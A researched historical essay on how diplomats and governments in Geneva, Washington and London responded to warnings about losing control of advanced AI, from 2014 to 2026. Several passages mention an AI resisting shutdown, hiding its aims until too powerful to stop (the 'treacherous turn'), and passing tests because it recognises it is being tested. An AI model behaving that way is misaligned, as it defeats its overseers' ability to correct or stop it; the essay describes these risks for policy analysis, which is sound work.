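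Gill asked a panel of five experts whether a "complete loss of human control" could ever be acceptable or desirable. The question makes sense only if commanders choose to give up control, so the phrase meant something quite different from the loss of control Bostrom feared. After a talk by the Belgian philosopher Dominique Lambert, Gill remarked that people working with machines tend to give them more and more responsibility, and suggested discussing this later. This tendency is close to the passive form of loss of control. Superintelligence does not appear in the summary.

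The delegates agreed to discuss the stop button and the extent of self-learning later. In its *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), the GGE on LAWS noted only that self-learning and self-evolution "have to be further studied".

The subject came up again in a debate over how to define autonomous weapons. In 2019 India proposed that the ability to learn by themselves, or to redefine their own mission, should be a key characteristic of these weapons. Costa Rica and Peru found this too restrictive. Such a definition would exclude a quadcopter that never changes its mission. Russia had argued in 2018 that the group should consider future weapons with an "advanced" level of AI, rather than existing systems. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), five states in April 2018 rejected any negotiation of new law: Russia, France, Israel, Britain and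 the United States.

The text that comes closest to describing a runaway machine is China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). The Chinese delegation proposed a legal ban, modelled on the one for blinding lasers, on weapons that have all of these characteristics:

- They carry enough explosive or other means to kill.
- They carry out the whole task without human intervention or control.
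- Nobody can terminate the operation once it has started.
- They kill regardless of conditions and targets.
- They learn from their environment and expand their abilities beyond human expectations.

China's proposal came close to naming the danger in the early warnings, because it described a machine that nobody can stop and that develops beyond its makers' expectations. But it covered only weapons with a lethal payload, and it did not suggest that a machine might resist being stopped.

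The ban would also have covered very little, because it applied only to weapons with all five characteristics. It would not have covered a weapon that nobody could stop but that did not learn, although that weapon would fail China's separate test for acceptable weapons, which people must be able to suspend at any time. On the security website Lawfare, critics of an earlier version argued that such a ban could be a symbol that implicitly legitimised other autonomous weapons. In interviews quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, Chinese delegates denied that the definition was narrow, arguing that rapid technical progress could soon make weapons that met it possible.

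Whatever the motives, talk of very advanced machines in Geneva tended to favour states that wanted to leave current weapons alone, which gave delegations pressing for a treaty a reason to distrust it. In March 2024 the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, an observer organisation, urged the group to stay with a "realistic assessment of technological realities" (GCSP, 2024). This was good advice for weapons already appearing on battlefields, but it excluded a danger that exists only in future systems.

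### What the talks taught diplomats

The talks gave diplomats some useful practice with issues that also matter for advanced AI, such as systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect and the difficulty of certifying a machine that keeps learning. Delegates asked whether a weapon that reprograms itself would need a new legal review before each use. Gill became the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology in 2022, so at least one person carried this experience into wider AI diplomacy.

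On the whole, though, the forum led diplomats to discuss autonomous weapons instead of existential risk. The Future of Life Institute, which knew the argument about superintelligence, attended in 2018, but its public letters to the forum were about weapons, the only subject the forum's mandate covered. A ministry could send an expert to Geneva every year, publish a position on human control and believe that it had dealt with the risks of AI.

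Governments showed little sign of wanting to discuss superintelligence anywhere else in those years, so it would be too strong to say that the Geneva talks displaced the subject. Without the talks, many governments might not have discussed AI at all.

### Beyond Geneva

States frustrated with the consensus rule turned to other venues. The Netherlands hosted a summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023, and South Korea hosted a second in Seoul in 2024. These summits widened the subject from weapons to military uses of AI in general, including human control over nuclear weapons. The United States issued its own declaration on military AI in the same period. A third summit, in La Coruña in February 2026, aimed to put the earlier principles into action, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). Austria hosted a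 separate conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024. All of these meetings were about military uses of AI, which is a different subject from civilian systems that resist their makers.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly ordered consultations in New York on autonomous weapons (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). The Geneva group continued its talks and finished three years of work on 5 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a definition. In Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), campaigners called the final report "significantly watered down" but noted that a record number of states now wanted to negotiate binding rules.

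On 21 November 2026, after thirteen years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules, but they did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Ziegler (2026) reported the outcome under the title *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The opposition came from the United States and Russia, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

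The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, the group's working draft from December 2025, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that finds, chooses and attacks a target without intervention. Rules based on that description would cover an armed autonomous quadcopter over a town, but not a network system that its owners cannot switch off, because that system has no weapon.

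## Washington, 2016 to 2024

In October 2016, while governments in Geneva were still deciding whether to set up an expert group on weapons, White House officials directly addressed the argument about superintelligence. They concluded that the danger deserved a mention but was too remote to shape policy. Loss of control first appeared in a binding American rule in 2023, and the next president revoked that rule less than fifteen months after it was issued.

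### What officials heard in 2016

In May 2016 the White House set up a subcommittee on AI under the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. The State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Security Agency all had seats. The White House also held public workshops and asked for written comments, and 161 people and organisations replied.

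The first workshops focused mostly on present-day problems. *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (Conn, 2016) reports that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni opened the series by arguing that there was plenty of time to deal with AGI later, and that many speakers agreed. A workshop in Pittsburgh that June was devoted to safety and control.

Some experts warned officials directly in their written comments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to control superintelligent systems, collected extracts from the comments in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Bostrom's institute proposed four research topics. One was interruptibility, or how to remove an algorithm's incentive to resist human interference, so that people could halt even a very capable system in an emergency. Andrew Critch of MIRI wrote that machine learning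 researchers often build something and see what happens, and that nobody should approach superintelligent machines that way.

Other comments took the opposite view. AAAI, the main American society of AI researchers, reported that most of the field was sceptical about superintelligence. It wanted the government to fund AI safety engineering but held that losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. The US Chamber of Commerce traced fears of rogue AI to the mistaken idea that machines would become sentient, though Bostrom's argument does not depend on sentience. Officials had good reason to give more weight to AAAI's opinion.

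### "Little impact on current policy"

The National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016. Officials wrote that superintelligent machines might exceed people's ability to understand or control them, leaving humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". They added that science fiction had long told this story, and they attributed to many researchers a more hopeful view of AI systems as helpers and teammates. The United States had therefore named loss of control as a possible danger, while judging it remote.

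That judgement was mostly about timing. Officials saw a "broad chasm" between general AI and existing systems, each good at one kind of task, and noted that decades of attempts to cross it had made little progress. They agreed with what they called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. In the cover letter, Obama's science adviser John Holdren and his chief technology officer Megan Smith wrote that it was "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed humans' broad intelligence in the next 20 years.

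Two footnotes supported this. One cited the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, which took forty years. It also contained a warning against assuming that a machine that solves one task will soon solve many others. The other expressed doubt that intelligence would grow explosively once machines could improve themselves, since it might equally keep rising gradually, even after passing the human level.

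Officials also wrote that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy", because in the near to medium term the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. They argued that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to tackle existing ones, such as security, privacy and safety, while investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. They thought the possibility of harmful superintelligence deserved some attention but should not be the main driver of policy.

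This is a strong argument, and Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, had made a similar one six days earlier (Baum 2016). An army wants a drone that kills terrorists without killing civilians, and people will want a superintelligence that trades shares without attacking anyone. In both cases the harm is a side effect of the machine pursuing its goal, so the same research could help with both. The White House report quotes five research problems of this kind from a paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, had spoken at one of the workshops and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The examples involve a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish sooner, or cover up a mess so that it appears to have cleaned.

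But the overlap is only partial. Interruptibility, the topic closest to the original warning, is not among the five problems, and engineers who work on cleaning robots have little reason to study machines that resist being switched off. Ordinary safety policy would not lead a government to track who is training the largest models, protect those models from theft or prepare an agreement with its rivals to slow development. These measures make sense mainly if the fears are justified, and they take years to set up. So the claim that policy would be the same either way is convincing for engineering research but much less so for diplomacy.

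The State Department told the subcommittee that it was watching three AI issues abroad: privacy, the safety of self-driving cars and the effect of AI on long-term employment. It did not list existential risk. The government had already discussed AI with Japan, South Korea, Germany, Poland, Britain and Italy. Officials recommended a government-wide strategy for such talks, with a list of topics to monitor.

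### How researchers replied

Officials declined to make superintelligence a priority, but they acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities. MIRI called the outcome "very promising".

Sceptics welcomed the same page for the opposite reason. In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, the Edinburgh AI researcher Alan Bundy (2017) praised officials for having "wisely" ignored concerns about machines supplanting humanity. Etzioni said the report had eased his worry that the media were misrepresenting Bostrom's work. Baum (2018) observed in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* that researchers who talk about existing AI usually find a welcome audience among policymakers, who share their priorities.

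The sharpest objection to waiting was a reply to Etzioni, not to the White House. Etzioni had surveyed AI researchers and found that 67.5 per cent expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years, which he treated as beyond the foreseeable horizon. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied that by this logic governments should also ignore catastrophic climate change. They noted that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. Simon's chess forecast shows that experts can also expect a breakthrough too early. Neither example shows when superintelligence will arrive, but a government that cannot know the date has a reason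 to prepare early.

Obama was more relaxed, telling Wired that autumn that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. He thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching. If it took three or five decades to arrive, he said, future generations would see it coming and figure it out. This assumes that people would notice the danger in time, which they would not in a treacherous turn, where an AI hides its aims until it is too powerful to stop.

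### The forecast ten years later

The 20-year forecast, that general AI was very unlikely by October 2036, is hard to reconcile with a survey that officials cited at the time. Half of the AI researchers in the survey thought general AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040, four years later.

Officials had also asked researchers which milestones would show that general AI was approaching. The answers fell into three groups: a single system handling broader and less structured tasks, a single method replacing many separate ones, and techniques for transferring what a system learns on one task to others. Large language models achieved much of this within a few years. Researchers' example of the first, a robot that does all routine housework as well as a person, has proved harder.

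Ten years later, halfway through that period, some forecasters expected general AI within months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

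The forecasters' main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. They calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November. Having been this surprised within three months, they could be wrong again, in either direction. Still, progress would have to slow drastically for the White House forecast to come true. AI is now speeding up AI research, which is the first stage of the process doubted in the footnote.

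### Competition with China

Donald Trump took office three months after the report appeared. His administration published its first National Security Strategy on 18 December 2017, and the Congressional Research Service's *The 2017 National Security Strategy* identifies great power rivalry as its central theme. The White House's *National Security Strategy* (2017) lists AI among technologies "critical to economic growth and security", alongside encryption, gene editing and nanotechnology. The headline of a 2018 article on the defence news site C4ISRNET, *Alexa, how does the US lead in military AI*, reflected the new focus on competition.

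The strategy calls for replacing the government's "archaic" research process with one that "rewards rapid fielding and risk taking". It also calls for stopping competitors such as China from stealing American technology, through counterintelligence, prosecutions and tighter visas for foreign science students. The word "existential" appears in a passage about Russia's nuclear weapons, which the strategy describes as the most significant existential threat to the United States.

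A month later, the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) went further. It said that rivalry between states, "not terrorism", was now the primary concern of American security, and listed AI among the technologies that would ensure the country could "fight and win the wars of the future". The Pentagon worried about misuse and about losing its advantage, because much of the technology would come from private companies and so would also be available to rivals and terrorists.

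A separate AI strategy, summarised by the Department of Defense (2018), includes a passage on AI safety. The Pentagon promised to invest in systems that were resilient, robust, reliable and secure, and in better ways to test them and explain their decisions. These measures would help a commander whose image recognition software mistakes a bus for a tank, but a system that performs well in tests because it understands that it is being tested would still pass. The Pentagon was more concerned about falling behind. It warned that Chinese and Russian investment threatened to erode American advantages, and that failure to adopt AI would leave the armed forces with irrelevant equipment.

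These documents changed both the tone and who was responsible for AI. In 2016 the science office had led the work, and the security agencies had taken part. By 2018 the Pentagon had its own strategy and its own AI centre, which concentrated on "near-term execution and AI adoption". In a pattern that scholars of securitization would recognise, AI had become a security issue, and the threat was another country's AI rather than AI itself.

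### The commission and the intelligence council, 2021

Congress followed the same logic when it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission. Its executive director wrote in the *Final Report* that its mission was to maintain the country's advantage in AI. The commissioners wrote of a "race for AI supremacy", although they thought the space race was a poor comparison.

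At least one commissioner, Jason Matheny, knew the extinction argument well. He had worked at Bostrom's institute and published a 2007 paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. Yet the first part of the commission's *Draft Final Report* (2021), on defending America, has eight chapters on subjects such as warfare, intelligence, technical talent and civil liberties, and none on AGI or loss of control. The closest is a chapter on "justified confidence" in AI systems, a phrase officials had also used in 2016. It refers to evidence that a system will work as intended. Such evidence is necessary for keeping control of advanced AI, but it was a much older concern among military engineers.

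The commission also urged the United States to declare that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from China and Russia. The proposal applied the idea of human control discussed in Geneva to nuclear weapons.

The intelligence community was more willing to describe existential risk from AI. Every four years the National Intelligence Council publishes a study of the next two decades for the incoming administration. The seventh edition, *Global Trends 2040*, came out in spring 2021. It described "existential threats" as those that could damage life on a global scale, and listed "runaway AI" among the ones people create, along with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It recommended strategies for surviving such events.

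The study named the danger clearly but very briefly. Its threshold, damage to life on a global scale, is much lower than extinction, and it did not explain how AI might run out of control. It was meant to help officials imagine possible futures and made no specific prediction, so no department had to respond. Analysts whose job was to look twenty years ahead could mention a danger that a defence strategy, which had to justify next year's budget, left out.

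### Declarations and orders in 2023

The State Department's main AI initiative in 2023 was the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it issued in February at the summit on military AI in The Hague. It published a revised version in November, which more than fifty states had endorsed by the end of 2024. The declaration's most relevant provision asks states to build safeguards into military AI, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The November version omits the February provision on human control over nuclear weapons.

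The safeguard is close to what Bostrom's institute had asked for in 2016. But a state could meet it with an ordinary off switch, because the drafters assumed that a faulty system would not stop people from switching it off. The declaration also covers only military systems, while private companies build the most capable models.

President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had used that much computation at the time. The order applied to models that could pose serious risks by helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by enabling powerful cyberattacks, or by permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

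The United States acted on the warning with that clause. The rule listed loss of control among its reasons, in words close to a description of the treacherous turn. The reporting duty and the threshold would have been the same if misuse had been the only worry, so the clause mainly affected what companies had to test. Two days later Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute in a speech in London, and the government began to hire people who could check the test results.

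### The Gladstone study

In November 2022, a year before the order, the State Department's bureau for nonproliferation commissioned a study of the worst harm that advanced AI could do. The $250,000 contract went to Gladstone AI, a company of four people that gave technical briefings to government staff. ChatGPT came out the same month, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction half a year later, so some American diplomats were interested in the subject before it was widely discussed. They specialized in stopping the spread of dangerous weapons, which may explain why they saw AI as their concern.

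Gladstone published the study on 11 March 2024. According to a summary on the security site OODA Loop, Gladstone's team warned that in the worst case AI could pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species", and AGI might destabilise the world as nuclear weapons had. The team distinguished weaponisation, its word for misuse, from loss of control, and argued that competition between laboratories made both worse.

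Their method was to talk to people. Over about a year the three authors consulted more than 200 officials, outside experts and employees of leading AI companies. They then proposed measures far stronger than any government had adopted:

- Congress should make it a crime to train models above a set amount of computing power. A new federal agency would choose the limit, and the team suggested one just above the level of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the largest models of the day.
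- Below that limit, companies would need the government's permission to train and release powerful models.
- The government should urgently consider banning the publication of such models' weights (the numbers that make a trained model work), with prison as a possible penalty.
- It should tighten controls on the manufacture and export of AI chips and pay for more alignment research.

The first page of the study states that it does not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government, and a department spokesperson repeated this to reporters. The study therefore has the same status as Finland's. It proves that the department received the warning, in more detail than any other foreign ministry, but the department did not endorse it. None of the main proposals became law. Gregory Allen, an AI policy expert at a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely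 to adopt the proposed limit on computing power.

The evidence was the weaker part of the work. Interviews can show what insiders fear, but they are poor evidence of how likely those fears are to come true. Gladstone's team asked some company employees for the chance that an AI incident would cause global and irreversible effects during 2024, and the answers ranged from 4 to 20 per cent. No such event occurred, but this proves little, since there probably would have been none even if the employees were right. A bigger problem was that the sample was small and anonymous, and readers could not check how anyone had reached a figure. The team acknowledged that the estimates were informal and probably biased. Gladstone also had a financial interest in the subject, since it sold briefings about it, and one of the three authors had left to run a political campaign group for AI safety.

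But the employees were describing systems that outsiders could not examine, and the companies had better evidence. The compulsory testing that Gladstone wanted would have produced some of that evidence.

### The memorandum of October 2024

In 2024 the government continued to both promote AI safety and compete with China. It sponsored a UN resolution on safe AI in March and held talks with China in Geneva in May, while tightening its restrictions on selling advanced chips to Chinese buyers. Biden tried to combine the two aims in a National Security Memorandum on AI, which he signed on 24 October.

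Most of the memorandum is about keeping the United States ahead in AI. It directed agencies to attract foreign experts, protect the supply of chips, treat the theft of American AI secrets as a top intelligence priority and adopt the best models faster. But it also made the AI Safety Institute the main point of contact between the government and AI companies. Within 180 days the institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models with such abilities.

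Those last two items are about loss of control, and a government worried only about terrorists would have had little reason to add them. The institute had already started work, and before the end of the year it and its British counterpart tested a model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The tests measured the models' skill at biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. Companies took part voluntarily, and the institute had no power to stop a release.

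The memorandum also required the State Department to draw up a strategy for promoting international norms on AI. Officials had recommended much the same thing eight years earlier. An accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove human involvement from decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### After the change of administration

Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order the same day, which ended the reporting requirement and its clause on evading human control. Three days later he signed an order that made American dominance in AI the aim of policy. In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. In June the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which continued to test models.

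The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose title began "Winning the Race", still recommended research on how to understand and control advanced models. It acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems were poorly understood, and it recommended the research because unpredictable systems are hard to rely on in defence. A programme set up for that reason could also help with loss of control, and its critics and supporters could both cite the same line, as they had in 2016.

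By autumn 2026 people who expected superintelligence within a few years were making their case to Congress. According to the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, testified on 30 September to the Senate subcommittee that handles disaster management, the government of the District of Columbia and the census. Six weeks later, in November, Kokotajlo, Lifland and other forecasters called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow the development of frontier AI, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They warned that companies were not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. In 2017 the White House had responded to the same fear of theft with visa checks and counterintelligence, and had assumed that the United States should build the technology first.

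## London, 2014 to 2023

Bostrom's institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge were among the institutes behind the early warnings. The British government published their argument in November 2014, eleven months before Bostrom spoke in New York. In 2021 ministers wrote that they took the risk of misaligned AGI seriously, and in June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety. Officials for science, business and digital policy handled most of the government's work on the risk until Sunak's own office took over in 2023. The Foreign Office played a small part throughout.

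### The chief scientific adviser's report

Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, chose innovation and risk as the subject of his first annual report. It came out on 19 November 2014 with a second volume of evidence by outside experts (Oxford Martin School, 2014). One chapter, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, was by two researchers at Bostrom's institute (Beckstead and Ord, 2014). It argued first that human activity threatens humanity more than nature does. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out in each century, their chance of lasting this long would be (1 − 1/500)<sup>2,000</sup>, which is less than 2 per cent. The natural risk is therefore probably below 1 in 500 per century, although the calculation has a weakness, since only survivors can make it. There is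 no similar reassurance about nuclear weapons, since President Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

For AI, Beckstead and Ord relied on Müller and Bostrom's survey, as the Finnish study later did, and used the replies of 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do most human jobs as well as a typical person by 2050, and an 8 per cent chance that the result would be an existential catastrophe. Beckstead and Ord advised against taking these figures at face value, because AI researchers are experts in building systems, not in forecasting their effects. They also described a 2009 panel of about twenty leading researchers who doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The panel had given no reasons and had not invited anyone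 who was worried. Beckstead and Ord concluded that nobody could rule out the danger, and that the government should include it in its horizon scanning, the routine search for distant threats.

An official who read the chapter would have learned that some experts were worried but not why, because the two authors did not explain why a machine might resist correction. In their introduction, they warned instead that AI might give a single country a decisive strategic advantage.

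Walport and Craig (2014), writing in *Innovation*, the adviser's own volume, responded cautiously to the chapter. They agreed that the government must constantly scan the horizon for conceivable disasters for which there is little evidence. They also warned against the "Pandora's box" argument, that a new technology may have unforeseen consequences which threaten the human race, because people had opened that box when they discovered fire. Their main advice was to judge a technology by its specific uses. With a genetically modified crop, for example, a regulator should ask which gene is going into which organism, and why. This is sensible for crops but hard to apply to AGI, which by definition has no particular purpose.

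The Government Office for Science noted that the views in the evidence volume were not government policy. The British government had received the warning but had not yet identified the danger in its own statements.

### Parliament's inquiries

In March 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into AI, after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its policy. At a hearing on 24 May, after some talk of *The Terminator*, the chair asked to draw everybody "back from the apocalyptic abyss". Owen Cotton-Barratt of Bostrom's institute, who was on the next panel, told the MPs that experts put the chance of human-level AI arriving in the 2020s at perhaps 10 per cent. He said it deserved attention even if it was decades away.

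When the chair asked what legislators should do, Cotton-Barratt replied that it was too early to try to write definitive answers to the long-term questions. He said they should instead make sure that rules for existing systems would still work if the systems became radically more capable. His institute, the Cambridge centre and two other groups also proposed a commission like the one Mary Warnock had led on the ethics of IVF in the 1980s.

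The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) came out on 12 October, the same day as the White House report. The MPs quoted the warning from Hawking and his co-authors that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake ever". They also mentioned Google DeepMind's work with Oxford academics on a "kill switch", the kind of research on interruptibility that Bostrom's institute had recommended to the White House. The MPs discussed this work under software testing, and their conclusions covered transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and checking that systems work as intended.

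The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended a standing Commission on AI to advise the government on any regulation needed to limit the technology's progress. The government replied in January 2017. The Royal Society (2017) welcomed the government's indication that it would draw on expertise to find the best principles and regulation, but ministers never set up the commission. Over the next two years they created an Office for AI to coordinate policy, a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and an AI Council of outside advisers. These bodies dealt mainly with economic growth and the responsible use of data.

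A House of Lords committee examined the same questions and reported in April 2018. It considered superintelligent machines but set them aside, writing that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) quoted this passage and objected to it.

They also proposed principles for a code on AI, the last of which was that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. UK Human Rights Blog's *Can we build AI that doesn't turn on us?* (2018) treated this as the main recommendation and as a response to AI that might outstrip human intelligence. However, the principle covers only power that people give to AI, and Bostrom was worried about power that a system acquires without permission.

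In June 2018, the business department, the digital department and the Office for AI replied for the government to a House of Lords committee that had asked ministers to build public trust and explain the risks. In the UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), officials promised to work towards "a more constructive narrative around AI". They refused to change the Ministry of Defence's definition of an autonomous weapon, which the peers had called out of step with other countries. The ministry counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand a commander's higher-level intent, so an armed quadcopter that picks its own targets would fall outside the definition.

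Martin Rees, the astronomer and peer who co-founded the Cambridge centre, called the report "timely and balanced" when the Lords debated it in November. A junior business minister replied for the government.

### Johnson at the General Assembly

On 24 September 2019, Boris Johnson became the first British prime minister to raise the dangers of AI in a speech to the UN General Assembly. He spoke late in the evening for about twenty minutes, and Arab News' *Limbless chickens, killer robots* (2019) reported laughs and baffled looks among the delegates. In the official text, *PM speech to the UN General Assembly* (Johnson, 2019), he asked whether AI would mean helpful robots caring for the old or "pink eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". He then asked whether synthetic biology would bring limbless chickens to the dinner table.

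UN News' *UK's Johnson warns of dystopian digital future* (2019) summed up the theme of Johnson's speech as the threat of AI "run amok", but the speech was mostly about surveillance. Johnson said that people had controlled earlier inventions, such as the steam engine, and might not control digital ones. His examples were a voice assistant that spies on its owner, an algorithm that refuses a mortgage, and governments that censor private messages. In each example, a company or state is using the technology or has at least chosen to install it.

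He said that the ethical judgements built into new technology should be open to everyone, and that like-minded states should speak up in the bodies that write technical standards. Above all, he wanted governments to agree on "a common set of global principles" for emerging technology, and he invited them to a summit in London the following year to work on this.

No such summit took place in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The closest equivalent was the Future Tech Forum, a general technology event that Britain hosted in London in November 2021. Johnson named the danger only on a generous reading, because his joke about terminators was an example of the fears he went on to reject. He told the delegates he was profoundly optimistic about technology.

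### The sentence in the National AI Strategy

In February 2021 the digital and business departments still shared responsibility for AI, while a unit answering to the Cabinet Office handled the government's own use of it, according to the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The peers had wanted a cabinet committee to set the direction. Ministers replied that they were considering a national strategy, which could cover such questions.

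In the UK Government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, ministers wrote that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unpredictable changes it would bring. Earlier in the document, they wrote that AGI might seem like science fiction, but that concern about systems that do not share human aims was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field", citing Dafoe and Russell's 2016 reply to Etzioni. They would focus first on existing systems, while also taking the possibility of AGI seriously and steering the technology in a "human-aligned direction".

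British ministers had now named the danger. Unlike the White House in 2016, they did not estimate how likely it was or argue that it should have little effect on policy. But they were less clear about the mechanism. They pointed out that AI could disrupt the world "long before any system 'wakes up'", as though the danger depended on machines becoming conscious.

The commitments that came with the sentence were modest:

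- The Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks, and would look at how much technical expertise the government had.
- Within six months, the government would set up horizon scanning to make itself more aware of AI safety.
- Over a year or longer, officials would work with defence, the security agencies and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.
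- The centre of government would consider both narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue.

Ministers announced no money for any of these commitments, although they reported having invested more than £2.3 billion in AI since 2014. Beckstead and Ord had requested the horizon scanning seven years earlier. The first commitment was small, but it responded to the original warning, because a government worried only about misuse would have had little reason to study "long term AI safety".

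The Office for AI published the strategy, and the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, and the digital secretary, Nadine Dorries, signed the foreword. The Foreign Office did not sign it. The international plans covered technical standards, democratic values and work with bodies such as the OECD, and included nothing about AGI.

The Integrated Review of security, defence, development and foreign policy, which Johnson had presented to Parliament that March, contained no comparable statement. It discussed preparing for unlikely disasters in general terms and treated AI mainly as a technology in which Britain needed an advantage over its rivals. It gave British ambassadors no guidance on machines escaping control.

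The sentence also had little effect on the next policy. In July 2022 the government outlined its approach to regulating AI and asked regulators to focus on high risks rather than hypothetical ones.

### Ten weeks in spring 2023

In February 2023 Sunak created a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which took over the Office for AI. On 13 March the government updated the Integrated Review and announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 the next day. On 22 March the Foreign Office and the new department published a strategy for international technology policy, based on openness, responsibility, security and resilience. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, dated the same day, asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.

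The white paper on regulation followed on 29 March. The government proposed no new regulator and, at first, no new law. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, to AI in their own fields. A central team, which did not yet exist, would watch for risks that fell between regulators. The white paper gave existential risk from AGI as an example of an unlikely but very severe risk.

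On 24 April ministers gave the taskforce £100 million to build British expertise and spread safe AI through the economy and public services. They compared it to the group that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. The taskforce would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

The tone changed a month later. On 24 May Sunak met Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI in Downing Street. Their joint statement listed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Six days later all three men signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Sunak responded that the government was looking at the matter very carefully, and that he had raised AI with the other G7 leaders and would raise it again in Washington.

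Officials sometimes meant misuse rather than loss of control when they warned about AI. In early June Matt Clifford, a technology investor advising Sunak on the taskforce, said in a television interview that within two years AI could help people make cyber or biological weapons that would kill many. Newspapers still reported his warning alongside the talk of extinction.

On 7 June, ten weeks after the white paper, Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety in the autumn. The summit would consider the risks of AI, including frontier systems, and how states could reduce them by coordinating. He met President Biden in Washington the next day. On 12 June he told an audience of technology companies in London that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He also said that the same three laboratories would give the government early or priority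 access to their models for safety research.

Six days later, the government named Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, as chair of the taskforce. That April he had called in the Financial Times for a slowdown in what he termed the race to God-like AI. Ministers had set up the taskforce largely to help Britain build and use AI, but under Hogarth it turned to testing models for danger. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, and the government said the risks it would study included the unlikely but extreme possibility that humanity might lose control of AI completely.

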